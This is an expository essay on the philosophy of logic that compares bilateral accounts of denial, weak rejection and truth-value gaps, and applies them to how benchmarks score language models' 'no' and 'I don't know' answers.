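Incurvati and Smith give a technical reason to distinguish denial from asserting a negation, which goes back to the logician Rudolf Carnap. If an interpretation makes every sentence true, including both A and ¬A, no classical rule for assertions leads from truth to falsehood on it, because nothing is false. The rules therefore fail to exclude this interpretation, even though "¬" does not mean negation on it. Rumfitt's rule from +¬A to −A does exclude it, since +¬A is correct because ¬A is true, but −A is incorrect because A is not false.

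Julien Murzi and Ole Hjortland replied that one might equally imagine all assertions and denials being correct at once, which brings the problem back. Incurvati and Smith answer that the meanings of the signs + and − rule out correctly asserting and denying the same content. Their answer works only if one already understands denial as excluding assertion, so the rules fix the meaning of "not" without explaining what a denial is.

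### Restall's coherence account

In *Multiple Conclusions* (2005), Greg Restall argues that denying a claim is different from asserting its negation. He uses assertion and denial to explain a notation that the German logician Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s. Gentzen wrote arguments in the form X ⊢ Y, where X is a collection of premises and Y may contain several conclusions. Critics object that nobody argues for several alternative conclusions at once. Restall takes X ⊢ Y to mean that it is out of bounds to assert everything in X while denying everything in Y. His account does not rely on the idea that premises oblige a speaker to draw conclusions.

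For example, it is out of bounds to assert that X was born in 1931 and deny that X was born in the 1930s. If denying A would put a speaker out of bounds, so would asserting ¬A, and if asserting A would, so would denying ¬A. Excluded middle becomes the principle that nobody can coherently deny both A and ¬A. Someone who abstains doesn't violate this principle, because they deny neither.

Ayhan (2023), in *Introduction*, calls Restall's account coherence-based bilateralism, in contrast to the warrant-based bilateralism of Price, Smiley and Rumfitt, who ask when a speaker has grounds for asserting or denying a claim. The difference matters for speakers who do not work out the consequences of what they say. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question about 1931 and "I don't know" to one about the 1930s. In Rumfitt's system, the first answer commits the model to answering "yes" to the second question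 too, which it has not done. On Restall's account, the two answers are coherent, although "yes" followed by "no" would not be. Restall thought it implausible that people assent to everything that follows from what they accept, and it is at least as implausible for language models.

Simonelli (2026), in *There is a Logical Negation*, shows that the two versions coincide if two principles hold. Under the first, which he calls "In", anyone committed to an act cannot coherently perform the opposite act. Under the second, "Out", if an act would be incoherent given what someone has already said, they are committed to the opposite act. "Out" is in effect Rumfitt's Reductio. Restall's account needs a principle of this kind to determine what a speaker should say, as well as what they should not combine. According to Ayhan, Restall seems to have since accepted the complaint about multiple conclusions,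 and in a later paper he explores a system in which each argument has one conclusion, as ordinary arguments do.

### Embedding and supposition

The signs + and − cannot occur inside a compound claim. "If −A, then B" is as meaningless as a conditional with "Hello" for its condition. Frege thought this made denial useless for analysing conditionals, but Rumfitt treats it as evidence that − is a real sign of force. "Is it the case that two is not a prime number? No" makes sense, whereas Rumfitt calls a question with "no" already inside it "gibberish". A speaker who wants to state a negative condition has to use ¬, which bilateralists have never proposed to abolish.

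The answer "no" to a conditional question can still be ambiguous. Rumfitt illustrated his view with a "no" to the question of whether the accused could have committed the murder if he was in Berlin. Bernhard Weiss noticed that if this "no" denies the whole conditional, Rumfitt's rules commit the speaker to asserting that the accused was in Berlin and denying that he could have done it, which makes the separate premise about Berlin superfluous. Most people would understand the answer as "If he was in Berlin, he could not have done it", which asserts a conditional that contains a negation. A benchmark that asks models to judge conditional claims would face the same ambiguity.

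Kürbis raises a more serious objection. Both derivations above contain a line that begins with "suppose", as does every use of Reductio. Supposing is a speech act, and bilateralists agree that one speech act cannot go inside another. If +A is an assertion, then "Suppose +A" is an instruction to suppose an assertion, which makes no more sense than supposing a greeting. He rejects both adding special signs for supposition and reading derivations as conditional assertions and denials. Incurvati and Smith describe a community whose members try out accepting a claim to see what it would commit them to. This is a recognisable activity, but the members seem to be supposing the content A rather than the act +A. Restall's account is less vulnerable to the objection, since one can describe a combination of acts as incoherent without performing or supposing any of them.

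The difficulty also affects abstention. In *Bilateralism*, Kürbis reports an argument by Weiss that starts from the plausible rule that anyone who asserts A may also assert that A is assertible.

1. Assert that A is not assertible.
2. Suppose −¬A.
3. Infer +A.
4. Infer that A is assertible, which clashes with line 1.
5. By Reductio, infer +¬A, and from that −A.

Moving from "A is not assertible" to a denial of A treats a lack of grounds for asserting a claim as a reason to deny it, which confuses "I don't know" with "no". Parallel reasoning leads from "A is not deniable" to +A, the assertion of A. By this reasoning, anyone who stated that the claim about Caesar's egg was neither assertible nor deniable would have to both assert and deny it.

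Rumfitt would reject the step to line 4, because he accepts that some truths are not assertible. Kürbis sides with Weiss because asserting A while denying that A is assertible looks inconsistent, and the disputed rule follows from that inconsistency by Reductio. A natural repair is to allow the step only where someone has actually asserted A rather than merely supposed it. But +A in line 3 rests on a supposition, so the repair implies that the + sign does not always mark an assertion. A speaker can still abstain in Rumfitt's system by neither asserting nor denying A, but a problem arises when the speaker tries to say within the system that there are no grounds for either.

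### Coordination and classical logic

Rumfitt wanted to assume the coordination principles only for simple sentences and derive them for compound ones from the rules for "not", "and" and the other connectives. This works for Non-Contradiction, but Ferreira's *The Co-ordination Principles* (2007) shows that it fails for Reductio.

His counterexample has three states of information. The starting state leaves open whether P is true, and it may develop into a state that verifies P or one that falsifies it. Reductio holds for P because the only state that rules out ever verifying P is the one that falsifies it, and the same is true with verifying and falsifying swapped. No state verifies "P and ¬P", so by Reductio one should be able to deny it in every state. But under the rules, a speaker can deny a conjunction only by denying one of its parts, and the starting state gives no grounds for denying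 either P or ¬P. A model that knows nothing about X's birth is in the same position. One would still expect it to deny that X both was and was not born in 1931, but Rumfitt's rules for "and" and "not" do not justify this denial without separately assuming Reductio for compound claims.

Rumfitt replied in 2008 that a sentence has a definite meaning as long as the grounds for asserting it do not overlap with the grounds for denying it, and that whatever counts against a denial need not support the assertion. He called Reductio "the hallmark of classicism, not of bilateralism". This reply defends the bilateral account of meaning but leaves Reductio without a justification from the rules for the logical words. In *Notion of validity for the bilateral classical logic*, Suzuki and Yamagata (2023) try to supply one by defining when a whole derivation is valid, instead of justifying rules one at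 a time. They prove that all of Rumfitt's rules are sound, including Reductio. Their proof does not assume excluded middle, but it relies on definitions that specify a set by reference to a collection that contains it, which some philosophers of mathematics reject. Simonelli notes that the problem also disappears in systems that allow several conclusions, where it is enough to assume coordination for simple sentences.

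Rumfitt's concession about Reductio weakens his case that bilateralism supports classical logic. He had argued that extending Non-Contradiction from A to ¬A requires the step from denying ¬A (−¬A) to asserting A (+A). If someone both asserts and denies ¬A, the negation rules turn this into denying and asserting A, which Non-Contradiction for A already rules out. Peter Gibbard found that a weaker rule is enough, namely that denying both A and ¬A leads to ⊥. Rumfitt objected that Gibbard's rule does not specify when a speaker may deny a negation, so it does not fully determine what negation means.

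Kürbis (2016), in *Some Comments on Ian Rumfitt's Bilateralism*, notes that this reply depends entirely on the demand for harmony, and constructs a rival system that meets the demand. In his system, one may deny ¬A after showing that −A leads to a clash, and anything follows from denying both ¬A and A. These rules are in harmony, but the resulting logic is intuitionist, and +A no longer follows from −¬A. Adding one half of Reductio, that +A follows if −A leads to a clash, makes the logic classical again. Two logicians can therefore use the same rules for "not" and still disagree about how assertion and denial are related. Kürbis seems right that bilateralism by itself does not settle the choice of logic. The choice makes little difference to the meaning of a "no", because −A and +¬A follow from each other in both systems.

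### What a three-way record needs

One might argue for recording denials separately as follows:

1. Answering "no" is different from not answering "yes".
2. Someone who records only assertions can record only whether the speaker asserted A.
3. Such a record therefore puts denials and abstentions together.
4. To keep them apart, one has to record denial as a second kind of act.

Premise 1 is true, and both sides accept it. *A Paradox of Rejection* describes assertion and denial as equally strong and opposed ways of taking an opinion, both incompatible with suspending judgement. Frege would agree that someone who answers "no" has taken an opinion, but he would call it the opinion that the opposite thought is true.

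Premise 2 is false. A unilateralist recognises only one basic act, assertion, but a speaker can assert both A and other contents, including ¬A. The scorer can therefore record whether a model asserts A and whether it asserts ¬A.

| Reply to "Was X born in 1931?" | Bilateral record | Unilateral record |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | asserts A | asserts A |
| "No" | denies A | asserts ¬A |
| "I don't know" | neither asserts nor denies A | asserts neither A nor ¬A |

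The records match row by row because −A and +¬A follow from each other in Rumfitt's system, so anyone can translate one into the other without loss. Neither record has a sign for abstention, which appears in both as a pair of blanks. The unilateralist only has to distinguish "does not assert A" from "asserts ¬A", which takes care about where the "not" goes. SimpleQA's three grades already separate abstentions from answers without recording any denials. When a benchmark counts "I don't know" as an error, it does so because it has no mark for abstention, and adding one doesn't require a theory of denial.

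The translation is exact for commitments, but it may fail for what a model says. A model could answer "no" when asked whether X was born in 1931 and "I don't know" when asked whether X was not born in 1931. A bilateralist would say that the model failed to follow the rule from −A to +¬A. A unilateralist would say that it asserted a thought in reply to one wording and withheld it in reply to another. Both describe the same two replies, so a scorer who records both answers loses no information by being a unilateralist.

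Recording denials separately would be more useful if some denials did not commit the speaker to the negation. Asked whether X was born in 1931, a model that answers "No, X is a pen name" may also be unwilling to assert that X was *not* born in 1931, either because it is only rejecting the claim or because it thinks the claim has no truth value. The unilateral record would then show no assertion of the claim or its negation, just as it would for "I don't know", while the bilateral record would show a denial. But allowing such denials requires giving up the rule from −A to +¬A, and with it the system that made denial seem compatible with classical logic.

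Simonelli keeps that rule and instead adds another act, which he calls a challenge. One can challenge an assertion without denying what it asserts. Someone who thinks the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", is neither true nor false would challenge both its assertion and its denial. Such a challenge is a definite response, but it is not equivalent to asserting A or asserting ¬A.

In Rumfitt's system, a speaker who both asserts and denies the same claim is thereby committed to every other claim. Simonelli keeps the four negation rules but drops the coordination principles, so that a speaker can do both, or neither, without this consequence. Some philosophers want to allow both for the liar sentence, which they take to be both true and false. Since −A and +¬A still follow from each other, the unilateralist can record this combination too, as asserting A and asserting ¬A. A scorer with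 a single column for "yes", "no" and "don't know" would have to discard one of the replies or record the conflict as "don't know". Two columns preserve the conflict, whether the second is headed "denies A" or "asserts ¬A".

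## Saying no without claiming the opposite

Heading the second column "denies A" instead of "asserts ¬A" would matter if people could say "no" to a claim without committing to its negation. The philosopher Paul Grice described such a case. X, Y and Z are standing for election, and someone says that X or Y will win. A listener who thinks Z also has a chance replies, "No, X or Y or Z will win." If this "no" meant that neither X nor Y will win, the listener would be predicting that Z will win, which is more than they mean.

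In *Weak Rejection*, Incurvati and Schlöder call this a weak rejection, as opposed to a strong denial, which commits the speaker to the negation. A weak rejection need not assign the claim a truth value. "X or Y will win" may well turn out to be true, and someone who thought Z was less likely to win could reasonably assert it.

### The evidence from ordinary speech

Speakers can also reject a claim because they lack information. Someone asked whether there will be a seminar tomorrow can answer "No, not as far as I know" without ruling the seminar out. Schlöder's *Assertion and Rejection* adds the case of a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If asked whether it will lose, its owner may say "No! I don't know that" without predicting a win. Imogen Dickie's examples involve a fault in the claim itself. Someone who answers "Did Homer write the Iliad?" with "No, Homer did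 not exist" would also reject "Homer did not write the Iliad" for the same reason.

A bare "no" usually commits the speaker to the negation. Incurvati and Schlöder compare it with "I don't believe it", which literally reports the lack of a belief but is normally taken to mean "I believe the opposite". Listeners likewise take "no" as a strong denial unless the speaker cancels that reading, for example by answering a question about Homer with "no" and adding that Homer did not exist. These examples are mostly invented, and the argument relies on how they sound to Incurvati and Schlöder.

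Weak rejections can also take part in inferences, which bears on the impasse between Frege and the bilateralists. Suppose X and Y are the only socialists standing:

- If neither X nor Y wins, there will be no socialist president.
- Will X or Y win? No, X or Y or Z will.
- So will there be a socialist president? No.

The inference seems valid, and its last "no" is as weak as the one before it. Frege would translate the second line as the assertion that neither X nor Y will win, and then apply modus ponens. This does not explain the inference, because the speaker has not made that assertion.

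### Which of Rumfitt's inferences fail

Incurvati and Schlöder understand a weak rejection as a public announcement that the speaker is refraining from commitment to a claim. Let ⊖A stand for turning A down in this minimal sense. A strong denial turns A down too, so +¬A still implies ⊖A, and +A still implies ⊖¬A. The two negation rules that fail are the ones that lead back to an assertion:

- from ⊖A, infer +¬A;
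- from ⊖¬A, infer +A.

Grice's listener is a counterexample to both, because they reject "X or Y will win" and would also reject "Neither X nor Y will win".

Rumfitt's coordination principles survive, but Reductio now yields less. In the election case it works like this:

1. Turn down "X or Y will win".
2. Assert "X or Y or Z will win".
3. Suppose an assertion of "Z will lose".
4. It follows that X or Y will win, which clashes with line 1.
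5. By Reductio, turn down "Z will lose".

Rumfitt's rules would allow a further step to the assertion that Z will not lose. Without the first of the failed rules, the reasoning stops at line 5, as it should for someone who gives all three candidates a chance.

Four of Rumfitt's other rules also fail. One lets a speaker who denies "A" and denies "B" conclude by denying "A or B", but Grice's listener can reject each of "X will win", "Y will win" and "Z will win" and still believe that one of them will. The rule behind Weiss's murder puzzle fails because someone can weakly reject a conditional without asserting its condition. The remaining two, proof by cases and the rule for proving a conditional, hold only if the reasoning uses no weakly rejected premises.

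One of the rules that replace them covers inferences like the one about the socialists. If asserting ¬A leads to asserting ¬B through assertions alone, then ⊖A leads to ⊖B. Incurvati and Schlöder prove that this rule, which may look ad hoc, is equivalent to allowing the step from ⊖¬A to +A whenever all the premises are assertions.

Reasoning from assertions alone remains classical. A speaker who rejects both "X will win" and "X will not win" must still accept that X either will or will not win. Restoring the inference from ⊖A to +¬A gives Rumfitt's system, so Incurvati and Schlöder regard his system as the logic of how people understand "no" by default. According to Schlöder, Rumfitt seems to have assumed in 2000 that his account also covered weak rejections, and conceded in 2014 that it did not.

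### "Perhaps" as a weak assertion

Without half of its negation rules, the system also lacked the harmony that Rumfitt had wanted. Incurvati and Schlöder (2019), in *Weak Assertion*, restored it by adding another act, which people perform by saying "perhaps". They argue that "perhaps" changes the force of an utterance, unlike "might", which changes its content. "Suppose it might be raining" is acceptable, but "Suppose perhaps it is raining" is odd. The natural positive answer to "Might it be resin?" is "Yes, it might be", but to "Is it perhaps resin?" it is "Yes, it is". Putting "perhaps" in front of a command turns it into a suggestion.

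To explain what the act does, they use Robert Stalnaker's idea that a conversation has a common ground, a set of things all participants take for granted. An assertion proposes adding something to the common ground, and the other participants may accept or block the addition. The table shows what each act does and, given a list of all the situations that remain open, when it is correct.

| Act | Effect on the common ground | Correct if A holds in |
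|---|---|---|
| Assertion, +A | proposes adding A | every open situation |
| Strong denial, +¬A | proposes adding ¬A | no open situation |
| Weak assertion, ⊕A | keeps ¬A out | at least one open situation |
| Weak rejection, ⊖A | keeps A out | not every open situation |

In the election, "X or Y will win" is true in two of the three situations still possible, so "perhaps" and the weak "no" are both correct. A plain assertion or a strong denial would claim too much.

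The multilateral logic, so called because it has more than two basic acts, uses the signs +, ⊖ and ⊕. Non-Contradiction and Reductio connect + with ⊖ as before, and the new rules connect both with ⊕:

- from +A, infer ⊕A;
- ⊕A and ⊖¬A follow from each other;
- ⊖A and ⊕¬A follow from each other;
- if +B follows from +A, then ⊕B follows from ⊕A.

The last rule, like the rule for conditionals, applies only to derivations that use no weak premises and do not remove a "might". The two rules for negation are again in harmony, since each can be reversed exactly. They also make "Perhaps not A" equivalent to a weak rejection of A.

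Asserting "It might be that A" is likewise equivalent to weakly asserting A. This explains why "It is raining and it might not be raining" sounds contradictory. The first half asserts that it is raining, and the second half, which is equivalent to "Perhaps it is not raining", rejects that claim. Incurvati and Schlöder also proved that the whole system matches S5, a standard logic of possibility and necessity, once one translates the signs.

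### The objection that a weak "no" is only a remark

A follower of Frege can object that a weak "no" is a comment on the conversation and not a logical act. People do use negation this way, and linguists call it metalinguistic negation. For example, someone who answers "Did we see hippopotamuses?" with "No! We saw hippopotami" objects to a word but agrees about the animals. If "No, Homer did not exist" contains this kind of negation, assertion and two kinds of "not" might be enough to explain every case.

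Schlöder replies that the person who saw hippopotami would say "yes" if the question used the preferred plural, but no rewording of the Homer question with the same content would get a "yes". His cases of ignorance are even harder for the objector to explain. If the ticket owner's "no" were really an assertion containing a special "not", then "This ticket will not lose, because I don't know that it will" should be a fair paraphrase of it. But that sentence sounds wrong, and it is difficult to hear its "not" as a comment on anyone's choice of words.

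Another version of the objection is that the speaker asserts that the claim is not assertible. Incurvati and Schlöder answer that an assertion proposes an addition to the common ground, while the speaker only wants to prevent one. Schlöder adds that if every objection to a proposal were itself a proposal, it would also need acceptance, and the proposals could continue without end. He admits that a basic act of accepting would solve this problem just as well as a basic act of rejecting. The argument therefore shows that conversation needs some act besides proposing, but not that this act must be rejection. He also grants that nobody has ruled out an analysis based on assertion and several special operators.

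Dickie objects that a "no" can have too many different grounds to be useful in logic. On a common view, a good inference passes on evidence from premises to conclusion, and a bare rejection does not indicate what evidence there is. Incurvati and Schlöder, in *Inferential Deflationism*, reply that inferences can pass on commitments instead. In an example they borrow from Gilbert Harman, someone believes that sticking needles into a wax doll of them puts them in intense pain, and that needles are now in the doll. These beliefs give the person no evidence of being in pain, but the person must accept that conclusion or withdraw a premise. Weak rejections can take part in inferences of this kind, so whether a weak "no" is a logical act depends partly on what logic is supposed to preserve. A benchmark designer can leave that question open, because a model can do more than abstain, without asserting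 either A or ¬A, by asserting "A is not assertible".

### When a "no" is correct

Many philosophers characterise assertion by a norm, such as Timothy Williamson's rule that one may assert only what one knows. Schlöder proposes a matching norm for rejection: one may reject a speech act only if it violated a norm. If nobody has made the claim, one may reject it only if asserting it would violate a norm.

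Combined with Williamson's rule, this implies that people who do not know when X was born may correctly answer "no" when they ask themselves whether it was in 1931. The answer is correct even if X was born that year, because they could not properly assert it. But if someone who knows the date tells them that X was born in 1931, they cannot correctly reject the assertion, because the speaker followed the rule. Ignorance is therefore a better excuse for a "no" on a benchmark that only asks questions than on one like *AssertBench*, where a user makes claims about the facts.

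Schlöder does not think this norm can define rejection. People learning the rules of a language need others to correct their mistakes, and they could not understand a correction if they first had to know a rule about corrections. He therefore takes rejection to be a basic act of registering that someone has broken a rule, much as any game needs a way to register an illegal move.

In *Bilateral approaches to meaning* (2019), a set of workshop abstracts from the University of Amsterdam, Leïla Bussière asks whether rejection is a single act. People reject claims as false or unsupported, but they also reject utterances that break a convention of the conversation. Bussière finds that theories based on the conditions for performing an act need separate conditions for these cases, while theories based on its effects can treat them together. In the same collection, Restall distinguishes strong from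 weak denial using the norms for yes-or-no questions, so the distinction does not depend on Incurvati and Schlöder's logic.

### Turning a claim down and taking no side

Ignorance can justify a weak rejection, but admitting ignorance is not necessarily a rejection. *A Study of Proof-theoretic Harmony in Multilateral Sequent Calculus* (Celli, 2026) describes weak rejection as opposing the addition of a claim to the common ground. Suppose Alice says that X was born in 1931. If Bob replies "I have no idea", he doesn't object, so the others can still take Alice's word for it. But if he replies "No, we can't say that", he is trying to keep the claim out. A speaker can also reject a claim by expressing doubt, without saying "no". *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* assumes that hearers by default come to believe what others assert, and counts an expression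 of doubt as a rejection because it blocks this default.

Abstention differs from weak rejection in that it treats a claim and its negation alike. *Towards Automated Proof-Theoretic Semantics* (2026) offers a reading of a three-valued logic in which suspending judgement is a separate act from asserting and denying. On this reading, if suspending judgement about A is incoherent, so is suspending judgement about ¬A. Someone who weakly rejects A, however, may either assert ¬A or weakly reject it too.

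An observation by Seth Yalcin supports the distinction. "Suppose it is raining and I don't know that it is raining" makes sense, but "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" does not. On Incurvati and Schlöder's account, someone who says "it might not be raining" rejects the claim that it is raining, while someone who says "I don't know" only reports their own ignorance, which is compatible with the claim.

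Incurvati and Schlöder's 2017 logic cannot on its own distinguish abstention from weak rejection. Write □A for "the speaker is committed to A". A speaker who is uncommitted satisfies ¬□A, while one who weakly rejects A satisfies □¬□A, a commitment to not being committed. The logic's axioms make these equivalent at any given moment, so any claim a speaker is not committed to counts as one they have weakly rejected. Incurvati and Schlöder say the difference appears as the conversation develops. A scorer therefore has to record what the model did, because it cannot infer this from a list of the model's commitments.

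### Four replies

Suppose a benchmark asks "Is it true that X was born in 1931?" and a model gives one of the four replies below. The third column shows what a scorer would record from the reply's first word alone, and the last shows a typical answer to the follow-up question "Is it false, then?"

| Reply | Act | First word | Answer to the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, that is false" | strong denial | "no" | "Yes" |
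| "No, we can't say that" | weak rejection | "no" | "No, we can't say that either" |
| "Perhaps not" | weak assertion of the negation | no verdict | "Perhaps" |
| "I have no idea" | abstention | no verdict | "I have no idea" |

If the claim is that X was born in 1931, a yes-or-no benchmark gives "No, that is false" and "No, we can't say that" the same mark. Both are marked right if X was born in 1934 and wrong if X was born in 1931. If half of 100 claims were false, a model that always replied "No, we can't say that" would get 50 right without calling any of them false. "I have no idea" and "Perhaps not" would normally count as errors. A careless scorer could make the worse mistake of recording them as denials. A program that searched the whole reply for the word "no" would find it in "I have no idea", and a judge model might read "Perhaps not" as a plain "no".

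Restricting the model to one word makes the problem harder to detect. People take a bare "no" as a strong denial unless the speaker adds something to cancel that reading, and a one-word format leaves no room to do so. Allowing "I don't know" as a third option lets the model abstain, but it still can't reject the claim weakly. It must either overstate its position with "no" or leave out its objection.

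The follow-up question separates strong denial from weak rejection, because only a model that is committed to the negation should answer "yes". To separate weak rejection from abstention, the scorer also needs the first reply, since neither model will call the claim false. In the multilateral logic, "Perhaps not" belongs with "No, we can't say that" because the two have the same consequences. A listener may still hear "Perhaps not" as leaning towards "false", which the logic does not represent.

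Some people call a claim "false" when they only mean that it is not true, so the follow-up question should test whether the model accepts the negation. "Is it true that X was *not* born in 1931?" does this more directly than "Was X born in some other year, then?" If X is a pen name, a model could answer "no" to the second question and still accept that X was not born in 1931. The word "then" may also invite the model to agree. A model with a general bias towards "no" could answer "no" to both the original question and the follow-up without rejecting anything. Even two sincere answers do not reveal the reason for them. A model that has no evidence about a real person's birth and a model that knows X is a pen name could each say "no" twice, and only their explanations would distinguish them.

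## Claims that are neither true nor false

A model that answers "no" twice because X is a pen name may have all the relevant information, including which two writers shared the name and when each was born. On some theories, "X was born in 1931" and "X was not born in 1931" then both have truth-value gaps, meaning that they are neither true nor false. No further fact about the two writers would settle when X was born, whereas the election result would settle whether Grice's claim was true.

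Bivalence, the principle that every claim is either true or false, fails in theories with truth-value gaps. If these theories are right, some benchmark answer keys need a third status for claims that are neither, and weak rejection has a use besides expressing ignorance.

### Where gaps might arise

"Mary has stopped smoking" and "Mary hasn't stopped smoking" both seem to imply that Mary used to smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* entry explains why this is a problem for classical logic, in which anything that follows from both a claim and its negation must be a logical truth. It is not a logical truth that Mary used to smoke. Frege and the British philosopher P. F. Strawson suggested that both sentences presuppose that she used to smoke, and that neither is true or false if she didn't. "The king of France is bald" would be neither true nor false for a similar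 reason. So would the pen-name claim, if giving X a year of birth presupposes that X is a person. Benchmark designers test for failed presuppositions with false-premise questions.

Vague words are another possible source. Suppose a line of people runs from a 90-year-old to a newborn, each born a nanosecond after the one before. If one person in the line is old, it seems that the next must be too, but repeating this step often enough leads to the conclusion that the newborn is old. One way to block the argument is to say that "This person is old" is neither true nor false of some people in the middle.

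The liar sentence, "This sentence is false", is false if it is true and true if it is false. Many philosophers conclude that it is neither true nor false, although some say it is both.

The most ordinary examples involve plurals. Suppose five patients took a drug and three of them improved. "The patients improved" does not seem true, because two did not, but "The patients didn't improve" does not seem true either, because three did. Both sentences seem to require that either all the patients improved or none did, which semanticists call homogeneity (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026, *Neither True nor False*). Adding "all" makes the sentences clearly true or false, since "All the patients improved" is false and "Not all the patients improved" is true. Speakers also tolerate exceptions, so few people would object to "The patients improved" if 99 of 100 patients had improved.

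Liar sentences rarely appear in factual benchmarks, but claims about "the patients" or "the studies" appear whenever a model summarises mixed evidence.

### Calculating with gaps

A theory that allows claims to be neither true nor false also needs rules for longer claims that contain them. The American logician Stephen Kleene published two sets of truth tables for this purpose, known as the strong and weak tables. *Many-Valued Logics* (Smith, 2010) sets out both. The two sets have the same table for "not" but different tables for "or". In both sets, "A or B" always has the same status as "B or A".

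| A | B | Not A | A or B (strong) | A or B (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true |
| true | gap | false | true | gap |
| false | false | true | false | false |
| false | gap | true | gap | gap |
| gap | gap | gap | gap | gap |

One works out an entry in the strong table by replacing each gap with "true" and then with "false", and looking up the results in the classical table. If the results are all the same, the entry is that value, and if they differ, the entry is a gap. "Paris is in France or X was born in 1931" is therefore true even if its second half is a gap, because the first half is enough to make it true. On the weak table, a gap anywhere makes the whole claim gappy, which suits the view that gappy claims are nonsense.

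Ordinary conditionals do not clearly favour either the strong or the weak table. Suppose Mary has never smoked but can run a marathon, and treat "If A, then B" as "Not A, or B", as Kleene did. "If Mary used to smoke, then she has stopped" does not presuppose that she smoked. The strong table correctly makes it true, while the weak table makes it neither true nor false. "If Mary has stopped smoking, then she can run the marathon" does presuppose that she smoked, so we expect it to be neither true nor false. The weak table gives this result, but the strong table makes the sentence true.

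Both tables make "A or not A" gappy when A is. The strong table does this even though "A or not A" comes out true whichever value replaces the gap in A. The result in the table depends only on the values of the two halves. When both are gappy, the table allows for both being false, which cannot happen when one half is the negation of the other.

Supervaluation, a method due to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, fills in truth-value gaps before evaluating the whole sentence. A claim counts as true if it is true on every way of filling the gaps, false if it is false on every way, and neither true nor false otherwise. Some semanticists apply this to plurals by letting "the patients" mean either "some of the patients" or "all of the patients". If three of five patients improved, "the patients improved" is true on the first reading and false on the second, so it counts as neither.

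| Sentence | "Some" reading | "All" reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients improved | true | false | gap |
| The patients didn't improve | false | true | gap |
| The patients improved or they didn't | true | true | true |

Supervaluation keeps "A or not A" true even when neither half is true. As a result, the status of an "or" claim no longer depends only on the status of its parts. Suppose half the nurses complained. "The patients improved or the nurses complained" also joins two gappy claims, but it is gappy itself, because it is false on the "all" reading and true on the "some" reading.

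### Denying a claim and its negation

Someone who thinks a claim is neither true nor false will not want to assert it or its negation, but may still want to reject it. Parsons (1984), in *Assertion, Denial, and the Liar Paradox*, uses the example of Paul Bunyan, the giant lumberjack of American folklore. Many people think "Paul Bunyan is bald" and "Paul Bunyan is not bald" both lack a truth value. They can reject the claim that he is bald, but if they can do so only by asserting that he is not bald, they have to assert something they also reject.

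Parsons rejects the thesis that denying a claim is always the same as asserting its negation, a thesis that Rumfitt's rules also imply. He argues that Frege assumed this equivalence and then appealed to economy to justify recognising only one act. But Frege explicitly limited his argument to thoughts that do not belong to fiction, and elsewhere he treated sentences from fiction as standard examples of sentences without a truth value. Frege's argument therefore leaves out the cases in which the equivalence is most doubtful.

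If Parsons is right, a list of the claims that people who hold a theory accept does not determine which ones they reject. Normally they reject just the claims whose negations they accept, and take no position on the rest. But if claims can be neither true nor false, they might either reject a claim whose negation is missing from the list or leave it open. Restall (2013), in *Assertion, Denial and Non-classical Theories*, therefore describes a theory by two sets of claims, one to assert and one to deny. Parsons illustrates the difference between rejecting a claim and asserting its negation with two positions that seem far from identical, rejecting everything and accepting everything. If rejecting a claim were the same as asserting its negation, and two negations cancelled out, these positions would be the same, because anyone who rejected both A and "not A" would assert both.

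Parsons mainly wanted to help gap theorists state their view of the liar. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". The paradox goes like this:

1. Suppose that L is true.
2. Then things are as L describes them, so L is not true.
3. This contradicts the supposition, so L is not true.
4. But "L is not true" is L itself, so L is true after all.

Gap theorists object to line 3. The contradiction shows that "L is true" cannot be true, but it may be neither true nor false, in which case its negation is neither as well and nobody should assert it. However, gap theorists also want to explain the paradox by saying that L has no truth value, and that seems to imply that L is not true, which is the negation they declined to assert. Parsons proposes that they deny that L is true without asserting that it is not.

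A denial of this kind is a weak rejection, but it expresses a more definite opinion than "No, not as far as I know". According to Restall, someone who thinks A is neither true nor false denies both A and "not A", while someone who is ignorant neither asserts nor denies either and is "open to the possibilities". He also distinguishes denying a claim from retracting it, since a speaker who retracts a claim may then have no view about it.

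Gap theorists do not all use "denial" the same way. Simonelli reserves it for strong denial, so he thinks someone who believes A is neither true nor false should challenge its assertion rather than deny it. The logician Graham Priest says such a person will deny A without asserting "not A". Simonelli considers the disagreement merely verbal, because Priest uses "denying a claim" for what Simonelli calls challenging its assertion.

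### The bivalent reply

Someone who accepts bivalence doesn't need weak rejection in these cases. Ripley (2014) says in *Embedding Denial* that a speaker who accepts classical logic can express disagreement with a claim just by asserting its negation. Such a speaker still has to explain why the examples look like truth-value gaps.

One can treat "Paul Bunyan is bald" as false because no such person exists. Its negation then means "It is not the case that Paul Bunyan is bald", which is true. One can also take "The patients improved" to mean that all of them did and "The patients didn't improve" to mean that none did. If only some improved, both sentences are false, but there is no gap because neither is the negation of the other.

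Some of the evidence fits this account of plurals. In an experiment by Tieu, Križ and Chemla that Nakshbandi and colleagues cite, 23 of 25 adults rejected both kinds of sentence about mixed groups. This result fits the "all" and "none" readings and a truth-value gap equally well. Križ and Chemla also gave people a third option, and adults often judged both sentences neither completely true nor completely false. This is harder for a bivalent theorist to explain, although the word "completely" may have led people who thought the sentences were partly true to choose that option.

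A philosopher who accepts gaps can also try to avoid treating denial as a separate act by adding a second kind of negation. The negation of a gappy claim is also gappy under the "not" in Kleene's tables, which logicians call choice negation, but it would be true under exclusion negation. "Paul Bunyan is not bald" would then be true, and anyone who wants to reject the claim that he is bald could assert that he is not.

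Parsons objects that exclusion negation brings the liar paradox back. If the "not" in L is of this kind, line 3 of the argument is valid, because L counts as "not true" whether "L is true" is false or gappy. He thinks no "not" in ordinary language works this way. When people say "I have *not* stopped smoking, because I never started", they stress "not" to signal that they reject the claim, without adding a special negation to its content.

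Ripley replies that this kind of "not" cannot be an act of denial, because it can occur inside a larger claim and a speech act cannot. The linguist Bart Geurts had pointed out that it fits easily into a clause such as "If Bryce doesn't have three helicopters but four". This objection works against Parsons's account of the word "not", but less well against the idea that people deny claims by answering "no", because a one-word answer cannot go inside an "if" clause. Ripley doubts that ordinary speech contains the kind of act gap theorists need, but sees nothing to stop them from introducing one, and the philosopher Hartry Field suggests that they could hold their noses while saying the sentence they reject.

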